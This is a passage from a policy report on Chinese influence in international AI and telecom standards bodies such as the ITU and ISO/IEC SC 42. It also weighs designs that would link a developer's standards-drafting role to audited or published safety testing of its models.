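There is no good evidence that certification has changed how a Chinese company tests or releases its models. Auditors normally report their findings to the client, so outsiders cannot see what the auditors asked the company to fix. Researchers could instead compare a developer's published test results, release delays and safeguards before and after certification, alongside those of similar companies without a certificate. Better results after certification might still have another cause, such as new Chinese regulations.

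The Shanghai forum also produced a partnership on standards for trustworthy AI, whose founders include CESI, Microsoft China and the German certification company TÜV SÜD. The partnership could eventually lead to certificates that foreign customers trust, but its stated task for now is to explore standardisation practices.

The Chinese risk management grades may affect developers sooner. CESI has announced pilot assessments under GB/T 46347 in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC expects state-linked and large private customers to start asking suppliers for grades, as has happened with other voluntary Chinese standards. A model developer that sells to banks would then have a commercial reason to improve its risk management, whether or not it had any influence in SC 42.

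## What a larger Chinese voice does to the standards

People who hold the security view expect standards to get worse as China gains influence over them. A standard could favour Chinese products by requiring techniques or formats that Chinese companies already use. It could carry political values, for instance by treating criticism of a government as a safety risk. It could also be so weak that companies can meet it without protecting anyone. The debate often treats these harms as one, although a delegation could fix a biased data format with a few amendments and would probably want to reject a text that required censorship.

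The best-known cases come from the ITU, and one has little to do with AI. They are still useful because Chinese organisations have more influence in the ITU than in SC 42, so any harm should be easier to see.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

In late 2019, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* used leaked documents to describe proposals from ZTE, the security camera maker Dahua and China Telecom. The companies wanted ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explains that the standards would let surveillance systems from different companies work together. A police force could then buy cameras from one supplier and face-matching software from another.

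Standards ordinarily help products work together, but the proposed ones would also make a large surveillance network cheaper to build. Axios linked the proposals to Xinjiang, where the Chinese surveillance industry grew by supplying the state's repression of the Uighur minority.

The companies' motive was at least partly commercial. The Financial Times reported that they were trying to open up markets in the developing world. The South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* that developing countries are more likely than others to adopt ITU standards as policy. A ministry with few technical staff may find it easier to copy an ITU standard than to write its own.

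Human rights campaigners called Chinese companies' proposals for facial recognition standards a threat to civil liberties, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). Hi-Network's *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023) quotes Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, as saying that virtually no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection attend the ITU's standards meetings. The engineers who attend can judge whether two cameras will exchange data correctly, but few are there to consider whether a government should connect the cameras at all.

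The press accounts describe drafts but do not establish which ones the ITU approved, so they are good evidence of what the companies wanted and much weaker evidence of what the companies achieved.

### New IP

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules that computers use to address and forward data across the internet. In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU's standards arm to design a new network with a new system of protocols, according to the Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that promotes an open internet.

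Huawei called the plan "New IP" and argued that services such as holographic calls and remote surgery would need capabilities that the existing internet lacked, including guaranteed delivery times. The new system would have used addresses of varying length and joined many networks that ran different protocols. Huawei suggested that the ITU's study groups adopt new "Questions", the ITU's term for the topics on a group's formal programme.

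RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, recommended against pursuing the work in its *Response to “New IP, Shaping Future Network” proposal* (2020). The Internet Society reports that European telecoms operators feared having to replace equipment before they had recovered its cost. They also wanted internet protocols to develop from the bottom up, in bodies such as the IETF and the IEEE.

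The most detailed reply was the IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020). It disputed the claim that the current network was designed only for telephones and computers, noting that billions of other devices already used it. It added that the speed of light limits how far a signal can travel in under a millisecond, whatever the protocol. Networks with separate address systems would need complex translation between them, and the IETF warned that the result would be "network islands". It asked the ITU not to accept proposals to change IETF technologies until the IETF had discussed them.

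These objectors were also protecting their own interests, the IETF its control over the protocol and the operators their investments. But their technical claims were specific enough for other engineers to check, and a delegation could find them convincing without distrusting China.

In July 2020, Huawei renamed the plan "Future Vertical Communication Networks". One of the two study groups involved postponed its decision until December (ITU, 2020). According to the ITU document list, China Mobile and China Telecom were among the sponsors of a paper on the "fundamental differences" between the renamed plan and New IP, and the United States and Canada submitted papers in response to the proposed Questions. The Internet Society considers the plan's substance unchanged.

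The ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting (virtual, 18 December 2020)* (2020) reports that 116 delegates from 34 countries could not agree on the text of the two new Questions, or on whether to create them. They also could not agree on consulting all Member States, or on continuing the discussion during that study period. The other study group also declined the work, and the Internet Society reports that the two groups stopped discussing New IP until at least March 2022.

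The ITU adopted none of the original plan, even though Huawei, two state-owned operators and a ministry had backed it and China has more influence there than in any other international body. Exovera treats the case as proof that the United States and its partners can stop a particular proposal when they make the effort.

That conclusion needs some caution, because parts of the plan returned as separate proposals starting in March 2021. They included one on "polymorphic networking" and another on security for services with guaranteed delivery times. The Internet Society lists these proposals but doesn't report which succeeded. A sponsor that fails with one large plan can try again with several smaller ones, each of which attracts less attention.

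In opposing New IP, the IETF could also claim responsibility for the Internet Protocol and cite decades of technical work. No body has a comparable claim to AI agents or model testing, so the response to a flawed AI proposal might be slower and less organised.

### The Chinese-led AI documents

Chinese-led AI documents have passed through ISO and IEC with much less controversy. Exovera describes a technical report on computational approaches to AI, led by iFlytek, that ISO/IEC approved as a project in May 2019. The US government put iFlytek on the Entity List that October over its alleged role in repression in Xinjiang. ISO/IEC still published the report in December 2021. The report is an overview and sets no requirements.

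The standard Chinese officials cite most proudly is ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality for machine learning. It describes how an organisation should decide what data it needs, then acquire, prepare, label, check and dispose of it. Fan Kefeng, a deputy head of CESI, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that "relevant EU institutions" had adopted the standard and that it had become an important technical reference for assessing compliance in the EU.

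According to the foreword to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European standards body CEN approved the text on 18 May 2025, and the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged. National standards bodies in 34 countries had until November 2025 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

Fan's description still overstates what happened. CEN is an association of national standards bodies, not an EU institution, and the 34 countries include Britain, Switzerland, Serbia and Türkiye. And the obligation falls on the standards bodies, not on companies.

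The claim about compliance is harder to support. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard has this effect only if the European Commission has requested it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The European foreword to 5259-4 mentions neither a Commission request nor any EU law. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the same ISO/IEC text lists "None" under directives or regulations. Both strongly suggest that the standard has no special legal weight, although the Official Journal would be the conclusive source. An auditor could still consult 5259-4 as a guide to good practice, and Fan may have meant only that.

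There is little sign of controversy in Europe. Lithuania's public enquiry on the ISO/IEC text ran from 31 January to 3 April 2025 and received no comments. One small country is weak evidence, but the timing of the wider process is consistent with it. According to catalogue entries for the two ISO/IEC drafts, the European versions of Part 4 and of Part 2, on measuring data quality, were at the same stage on the same day in November 2024. The European committee seems to have been adopting a series of standards without treating the Chinese-led part differently.

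The subject of 5259-4 also gave delegates few reasons to object. Its scope excludes specific services, platforms and tools, so a company cannot easily use the standard to sell its own product. By contrast, the sponsors of the surveillance proposals sold the cameras those proposals covered.

However, a document that passes without dispute is not always harmless. Exovera reports that the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has supported Chinese military modernisation and developed technology for the domestic security services, led an ISO/IEC project on annotating emotions in data. The committee approved it in January 2020. A common way of labelling emotions is equally useful for customer-service robots and for cameras that watch people under interrogation. Ansari's complaint about the ITU may apply here too, since engineers who build user interfaces are not the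 people most likely to raise the risk of such surveillance.

### How Chinese delegates vote and how often they win

Neither the ITU nor ISO publishes a record of how members voted on each standard, so outsiders cannot directly test claims about Chinese voting. The available evidence consists of anecdotes, interviews and counts of documents.

Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings were under orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. They call this a blatant violation of the rules and norms of standards bodies. But they found few such reports, and most were about bodies whose members are governments, such as the ITU. Exovera cites interviews in which standards participants said Chinese delegates rarely block anything and tend to use the rules cleverly instead of breaking them.

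The risk of bloc voting depends on who holds the votes. An order to vote together can matter where each company has a vote, as in the IEEE's entity projects. In SC 42, Chinese experts share one national vote, so China can form a bloc only with other countries.

No study cited here measures whether partner countries follow China's lead. China does build support among its neighbours, as it did for the joint Asia-Pacific proposals to the ITU's 2024 assembly, but New IP suggests that this support has limits. A paper explaining the renamed plan came from a Beijing university, China Mobile, China Telecom, Huawei and Huawei's German subsidiary, and no foreign government sponsored it. Other countries may have supported the plan in the meeting, but not enough to produce a consensus.

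SAC's records would not settle the matter either. Exovera found that Chinese standards committees use their reporting forms to state how many votes they should have cast and how many they did. These figures measure diligence, and a committee gets the same credit for supporting a foreign proposal as for opposing one.

The best data on how often work items, or drafting projects, succeed come from the ITU. Exovera examined 2,766 of them from 2017 to 2022. Chinese organisations were named supporters of 646, about 23 per cent. The ITU marked only two of the 2,766 as "not approved", and neither had a Chinese sponsor.

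Only two items in the count were rejected, so the absence of Chinese-backed items among them does not show that Chinese proposals never fail. If Chinese-backed items had failed at the same rate as the rest, there would still have been a 59 per cent chance that neither rejected item was Chinese-backed. The count also treats discontinued projects as a separate category, so a weak proposal that its sponsors quietly dropped would not appear as a failure. New IP probably would not appear as one either, because the study groups refused it as a Question, before it could produce work items.

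Another Exovera comparison is more informative because it concerns a subject on which China and the United States competed. From 2017 to 2021, one ITU Question covered the transport networks that carry 5G traffic.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions submitted | 374 | 134 |
| Work items with a supporting member from the country | 25 | 12 |
| Work items with an editor from the country, out of 70 | 14 | 31 |
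| Rapporteurs (who lead work on the Question) | 0 | 2 |

China submitted almost three times as many documents as the United States, but Americans edited more than twice as many of the texts. Exovera could not tell which country got more of what it wanted. The American figures may include some people from Futurewei, Huawei's subsidiary in the United States, because the ITU assigns a company to the country where it has its headquarters. Still, the table gives reason not to treat the volume of Chinese submissions as a measure of control.

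Subsidies explain some of the volume of Chinese submissions. In 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan to an organisation that helped write an international standard. Exovera also reports that Chinese government bodies have encouraged members to split their submissions into several smaller ones. Standards experts complain that many of the resulting submissions are not really technical and solve no problem.

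There is no comparable success rate for ISO and IEC. One can't be calculated from the 505 proposals and 285 standards that Wong and Fedasiuk cite for 2025, because the 285 are attempts to lead a standard, not successful ballots. Most of the known Chinese proposals in SC 42 have gone ahead, but there is little public record of proposals that failed in a working group.

### Which harm the evidence supports

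The strongest evidence that Chinese influence produces standards favouring Chinese products comes from the ITU, and even that mostly concerns what companies attempted. The surveillance proposals came from companies that sold surveillance equipment, and New IP came from a company that sells network equipment.

The Chinese-led AI documents in SC 42 mostly cover processes and descriptions, which give a supplier little advantage. Standards for connecting AI agents or scoring models could give a larger one. Exovera found that Chinese editors led all of the ITU's standards on performance indicators for smart cities, and argues that controlling these metrics lets China influence what levels of security and data sharing seem acceptable. If the ITU or SC 42 adopted a Chinese benchmark for large models, its choice of tests could similarly make some developers' models look better than others.

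International AI standards contain little of the political content found in China's domestic AI rules. The clearest trace is the phrase "mainstream social values" in an early draft of TS 25568, the guidance on generative AI risks, and other countries can still remove it. The surveillance proposals are a more serious precedent, because a text that only describes how cameras exchange data can serve a repressive purpose without using political language, and a delegate who searches drafts for censorship clauses would miss it.

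Political rules may also spread without the committees' help. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected EU rules to spread further than Chinese ones. They thought Chinese rules could spread mainly through the products Chinese companies export and through governments that share the Communist Party's regulatory aims. Neither route requires a Chinese engineer to hold a drafting role in SC 42. Chinese open-weight models have spread rapidly since the forecast, which makes the export route more important than it looked in 2022.

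Of the possible harms, weak protection is the best supported by the evidence on AI, but China is not its main cause. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, which China is not credited with leading, already leave developers to decide how much risk to accept. The vague wording in the early draft of TS 25568 adds to the problem.

Some Chinese proposals would instead make the standards more demanding. According to 人民日报海外版, China has proposed an international standard on the security of services that run large models for customers. It covers attacks in which hidden instructions take over a model, and leaks of one customer's data to another. These threats are specific enough for engineers to test for, and the current management standards offer nothing that specific.

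If foreign delegations gave a Chinese developer a drafting role in return for a vague safety commitment, the developer could write an equally vague standard. Other delegations would have to catch this in their comments on the draft, which would take people who know how developers test frontier models.

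## Ways to tie standards work to safety practice

Anyone who offers a Chinese developer more influence in return for safer practice needs a benefit they can withhold and a way to check what the developer does. Supporting the developer for a drafting role in return for a promise provides no such check and only weak control over the benefit. The five designs below try to improve on this.

| Design | Who controls the benefit | Effect on non-signers | Check on the developer | What a Chinese developer would gain |
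|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts depend on safety practice | National bodies in SC 42 | Lose posts if enough delegations agree, but can still take part | None exists | Little, since Chinese experts already hold posts |
| Signatories write a specification | The signatories, until ISO and IEC vote | Miss the drafting, though their national bodies vote | A published safety framework as the price of entry | A drafting role without SAC's nomination |
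| Commitments name a standard and an auditor | Certification bodies | Can buy the same certificate | Regular outside audits | A claim that outsiders can test |
| Certificates count only with published tests | Regulators and buyers | Lose sales if they publish nothing | Published results that a second laboratory can repeat | Test results that foreign customers accept |
| Joint testing leads to a joint proposal | The institute that sends the invitations | Miss the testing, but can join the later committee work | The tests themselves | Methods, experienced partners and results to cite |

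### Posts that depend on safety practice

A rule could require every project leader, editor and convenor in SC 42 to come from an organisation that keeps published safety commitments. SC 42 could not make this rule binding by itself. JTC 1 no longer has its own supplement, so ISO/IEC have no procedures for information technology alone. A condition for AI developers would therefore have to go into rules that also govern committees on unrelated subjects such as screw threads and medical gloves.

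It would also be easy to get around. CESI trains no frontier models, so SAC could comply by nominating someone from CESI instead of someone from Alibaba, and Alibaba's engineers could keep writing the text as ordinary experts.

ISO and IEC also have to protect their documents' status as international standards. The WTO committee on technical barriers to trade uses six principles to judge whether a standard is international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", which concerns poorer countries' ability to take part. A condition that mainly large, rich laboratories could meet would be hard to reconcile with openness and the development dimension.

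Delegations could apply the condition informally when they choose convenors. But according to ISO, a committee needs no ballot if only one person stands, so a delegation that wanted a safety record to count would first have to find a rival candidate.

Committees may also appoint vice-chairs. JSA (2026) explains that the chair and committee manager propose the candidate and two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve. A vice-chair serves three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and should have real duties. SC 42 could create a vice-chair for frontier safety and seek a candidate whose employer publishes its tests. Nobody would have to give up an existing post, but the nomination would have to come from an American chair and a manager who works for ANSI.

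Influence in standards bodies would give a Chinese developer little that Chinese organisations don't already have. SESEC reports that at the JTC 1 meeting in Chengdu, Chinese experts won re-election as convenors of the groups on smart cities and unmanned aircraft. Another Chinese expert chairs the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, where he had to answer questions from Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom about the scope of its work. According to Xinhua, SAMR already presents TS 25568 as the world's first international standards proposal on generative AI governance.

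If posts in SC 42 became conditional, China might move work to forums it leads. The Chinese government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation that could become such a forum on 26 July 2025, the day Premier Li Qiang presented the country's action plan for global AI governance, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The organisation, potentially based in Shanghai, would coordinate international efforts and complement the UN's work.

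The plan gives China reasons to stay in the existing bodies. One of its 13 points calls for dialogue among national standards bodies and for using the ITU, ISO and IEC to reach consensus. It also calls for faster work on technical standards for security, industrial applications and ethics, and for more inclusive and compatible standards systems. It supports a unified system of standards for computing power, and standards for AI's energy and water use. A standard from a new organisation in Shanghai would lack the trade status of an ISO or IEC standard unless the organisation met the same openness tests. The threat to leave is therefore weaker for standards that China wants other countries to write into regulation.

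### A specification that signatories write

Developers that have signed safety commitments could write a specification together and then ask ISO and IEC to adopt it. They would draft it outside SC 42, so they could decide whom to admit to the group.

ISO and IEC have long had faster routes for finished texts. Under the old JTC 1 procedure, an approved outside organisation could submit a publicly available specification directly to a ballot of national bodies, skipping the working draft and committee draft stages. The Linux Foundation used this route for SPDX, a format for listing the components in a piece of software, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021.

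In October 2026 a single Adoption Process replaced both this procedure and the general fast track. The new Directives have one procedure for proposals from committees and liaison organisations, and another for "Recognized Submitters". A new group of signatories would start as neither a liaison organisation nor a Recognized Submitter. It could apply for either status, which might take months, or work inside an organisation that already has one.

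The group could require each member to publish a safety framework before joining. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI would then be unable to help write the text until they published the frameworks they promised under the Seoul commitments, so *q* in the earlier inequality would be zero for them. Anyone could check whether a framework existed, but not whether the developer followed it, so the group might also require a yearly report on how the developer had applied it.

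Zhipu would also gain a drafting role that did not depend on SAC's nomination. The role's value would depend on whether anyone outside the group used the specification.

Writing standards in a closed group is risky under trade law. In a dispute over US "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition in a regional dolphin conservation agreement. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2012 that the definition was not an international standard, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation and the existing parties had to agree unanimously. A standard written by a group of signatories that picked its own members could face the same objection. Adoption by ISO and IEC after an open ballot would probably solve much of the problem, since every national body could vote on the text.

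Competition law raises a similar problem. In the US case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust liability. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standards agreement normally does not restrict competition if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone has access to the standard on fair terms. A group open only to signatories would fail the first condition. That would not make it illegal, but its lawyers would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harm to excluded rivals.

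The group could lower both risks by admitting any developer that met a published condition, whatever its country, and by inviting public comments on each draft. Excluding companies for what they had failed to publish would be easier to defend than choosing members by invitation.

The Chinese companies that had helped write the text would have no vote on its adoption. SAC would vote, and its officials might not see the text until the ballot opened. Fort expects similar trouble for standards written by a small group of governments, including resistance from the traditional standards bodies, which would lose their leading position. The signatories could reduce the risk by sending drafts to CESI from the start, but Chinese ministries would then have a say before any foreign delegation.

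ISO also publishes International Workshop Agreements, which participants negotiate in workshops outside the committees. DeepSeek could send an engineer to one without a nomination from SAC. But the workshops have to be open, so signatories could not reserve one for themselves.

### Commitments that name a standard and an auditor

A safety commitment could require the developer to meet a particular standard and let an outside auditor verify that it does. For example, a developer might promise to obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by a fixed date, to include the training and release of its most capable models in the certificate's scope, and to publish its risk criteria. The last two promises matter because ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company choose both the scope and the criteria.

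This design is the easiest to start because it needs neither SAC's nomination nor a vote in SC 42. The AI Industry Alliance could add the clause to its next set of commitments, or a company could adopt it alone.

An auditor could check the management system but could not certify that a model was safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute warning that evaluations cannot yet provide "certification". Small changes to a test's prompts can significantly alter the result, and testers cannot foresee every way a system might cause harm.

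Some proposals would divide testing and auditing between private auditors and public bodies. Private auditors, accredited for their own governance and compliance with standards, would run routine benchmarks and audit a developer's governance and security. Public bodies with security clearance would test for the most serious risks, and those tests can require access to a model's weights. Zhipu is unlikely to give its unreleased weights to a British or American agency, or OpenAI to a Chinese one. Each country's institute would therefore have to test its own developers, and other countries would have to decide whether to believe the results.

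Non-signers can also buy ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it cannot be an exclusive reward. It would give a Chinese developer a compliance claim that foreign customers could check. A developer that had promised to comply with 42001 would also have a stake in the standard's next edition and would want to take part when SC 42 discussed a revision. From May 2027, committees will set "stability dates" for their published documents and decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw each one.

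That interest would not necessarily favour safety. Certified companies might resist new controls for frontier models because they would have to pay for them. If competitors bound one another to comply, they would also lose the protection that the European guidelines give to voluntary standards. Each developer could avoid this by promising separately to comply.

### Certificates that count only with published tests

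Regulators and large buyers control access to sales, which developers want more than a role in drafting standards. A health ministry could require the developer to publish specified safety tests of the model before it accepts a supplier's 42001 certificate. Developers that published nothing would lose the contract, whether or not they had signed a safety commitment.

The ministry could ask a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests. The results would still need careful interpretation. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test probably does not pose that risk, while one that can is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that answers biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Publishing the full questions and answers could help attackers, so a developer might have to publish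 only the method and scores and show the rest to the laboratory.

Chinese companies would get the foreign recognition of test results that they already want. A clear rule on which tests count would help them more than a vote on a committee draft. According to SESEC, Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the European AI standards committee, has proposed a related tool, the AI Solution Quality Index. It would rate an AI product for a particular use on about 20 indicators, rather than simply pass or fail it, so that buyers could compare suppliers. A buyer could ask for published safety tests as one of the indicators.

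Trade rules restrict regulators more than purchasers. A government that regulates products has to treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike, restrict trade no more than its objective requires, and follow relevant international standards unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. It could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inadequate because it requires no dangerous-capability tests. That argument might succeed, since health, safety and national security are legitimate objectives, but a rule requiring such tests would have to apply to American and European models too. These trade rules cover goods, so it is less clear how they apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

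Governments have more freedom when they buy for their own use, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade does not cover their purchasing specifications. A separate WTO agreement on procurement protects only suppliers from its members, and China was not a member as of 2025. Private buyers have even more freedom than governments.

The rule would leave two gaps. A hospital has good reason to test whether a model gives wrong doses but much less reason to pay for tests of whether it helps someone attack a power grid, so regulators would have to require those tests. Anyone can also download an open-weight model without buying it, so the rule would reach DeepSeek only through the companies that host its models for paying customers.

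Beijing could copy the idea, and Chinese buyers might then demand that foreign developers publish scores on CAICT's benchmark, which includes questions on "sensitive politics". To avoid legitimising this, a regulator could limit its own list to benchmarks for dangers that both countries recognise, such as help with cyberattacks.

### Joint testing that leads to a joint proposal

A foreign safety institute could invite a Chinese developer to test models together, work out a common method and then propose it as a standard. The institute would have full control of the benefit because it would choose its partners without a committee vote. It could make published results a condition of taking part.

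Scholefield and colleagues describe a precedent among allies, in which the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. China had no official national institute when they wrote, but they cite research that found five Chinese organisations together performing the functions of one, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the standards committee TC260. An institute that invited Shanghai AI Laboratory would gain a partner that already uses British testing software.

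The developer would gain methods, experienced colleagues and results it could cite in a draft standard. This suits a company such as Zhipu, which has no identified role in standards work, better than it suits Huawei. Safety would improve before any standard existed, because the tests would have to come first.

Fort notes that such work between American and Chinese institutes would probably happen in private, which would weaken its legitimacy. Taking the result to SC 42 would partly address that criticism.

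The main danger is that testers would learn too much from one another, because a good method for measuring whether a model can break into a network also helps developers make it better at doing so. The partners could share reporting formats, scoring rules and harmless sample tasks while each kept its dangerous test questions private.

### Channels open in late 2026

European and Chinese standards bodies are already talking about some of this. According to CEN-CENELEC, Hallensleben's July talks in Shanghai looked for ways the two regulatory approaches could complement each other. Participants in a roundtable at the same forum, including people from BSI and CESI, agreed to explore mutual recognition of tests.

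BSI and CESI also launched joint guidelines on industrial robots and other AI with a physical body, which will cover functional safety and ethics. The Russian Academy of Sciences is another partner, which may limit how far European governments want to take the project. Neither SESEC nor CEN-CENELEC reports a joint proposal to SC 42 or any condition tied to a developer's safety commitments. CESI is the more useful contact for such a proposal because, as ANSI notes, it also hosts the secretariat of TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee.

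The American channel is more political. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the new dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports that he said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

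AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told other leaders the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

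None of these accounts mentions discussion of technical standards. Exchanging test practices is still relevant, since a shared practice could later become a draft test method. But Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. New American controls on chip exports through third countries also took effect on the day of the summit. A bilateral proposal to SC 42 therefore looks unlikely soon, and a European or Singaporean host has better prospects.

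### An example, from invitation to published standard

Suppose that in January 2027 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority invites Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud, an American developer and a European one to compare tests of whether their models help with cyberattacks. Each must agree to publish its results. The group aims to write a technical specification for reporting such tests, including which model version was tested, what access the testers had, how many attempts they made and what they counted as success. The specification would complement Singapore's proposed standard on benchmarking and red teaming.

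The ballot periods in the table come from the Directives. The times for the outline and working draft are roughly based on the record of TS 25568, and the other durations are estimates.

| Stage | Time | Dates | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation and terms | 3 months | January–March 2027 | A developer refuses to publish, or a government objects |
| Joint tests | 9 months | April–December 2027 | The companies cannot agree on what counts as success |
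| Outline in a working group | 6 months | January–June 2028 | Experts find that it duplicates the existing testing project |
| Proposal ballot | 12 weeks | July–September 2028 | Too few votes, or too few countries offering experts |
| Working draft | 15 months | October 2028–December 2029 | Experts remove the details that make reports comparable |
| Committee draft and comments | 6 months | January–June 2030 | A delegation sustains its opposition |
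| Approval ballot | 8 weeks | July–August 2030 | More than a third of the votes that count go against it |
| Publication | 2 months | September–October 2030 | Few developers use it |

The whole process takes 46 months. The project reaches its approval ballot about 21 months after SC 42 accepts it, well within the new 36-month limit. If the group registers the outline as a preliminary work item, it has 24 months to turn it into a proposal. New projects must also fit SC 42's business plan, so the group would need to raise the idea with the committee's leaders early.

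Several terms end in late 2027, just before the outline arrives, so those leaders may have changed by then. A Chinese convenor of the trustworthiness group might welcome a project with Chinese participants, but an American delegation might then be more suspicious of it.

The ballot is a larger hurdle. SC 42 had 39 P-members in August 2024, according to Fort. If all 39 cast votes that counted, the proposal would need 26 in favour. Developers have no votes, so each of the four would have to persuade its own national body, which might not have taken part in the tests. Zhipu would have to bring SAC into the project during 2027. Otherwise, SAC could vote against the proposal, or it could decline to nominate Zhipu's engineer as an expert, and the company would lose its place in the drafting just as the work became official. A developer might be able to join another country's mirror committee through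 a foreign subsidiary, but doing so against SAC's wishes would be risky at home.

Singapore would lose control over the benefit once SC 42 accepted the project. Any national body could then nominate engineers from companies that had published nothing, and those engineers would have as much say over the draft as Zhipu's. To keep some pressure on the original partners, Singapore could repeat the tests each year and invite only the partners that were still publishing.

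The models would also change greatly between 2027 and 2030, so a specification that fixed the test tasks would be out of date when it appeared. The example therefore covers only the reporting format, which could still apply to a much more capable model, with each institute replacing its test tasks as needed.

If SC 42 rejected the proposal in September 2028, the partners could offer the text to the ITU or start an IEEE project. By then, two Chinese developers would have published test results that outsiders could compare with results from two foreign developers.
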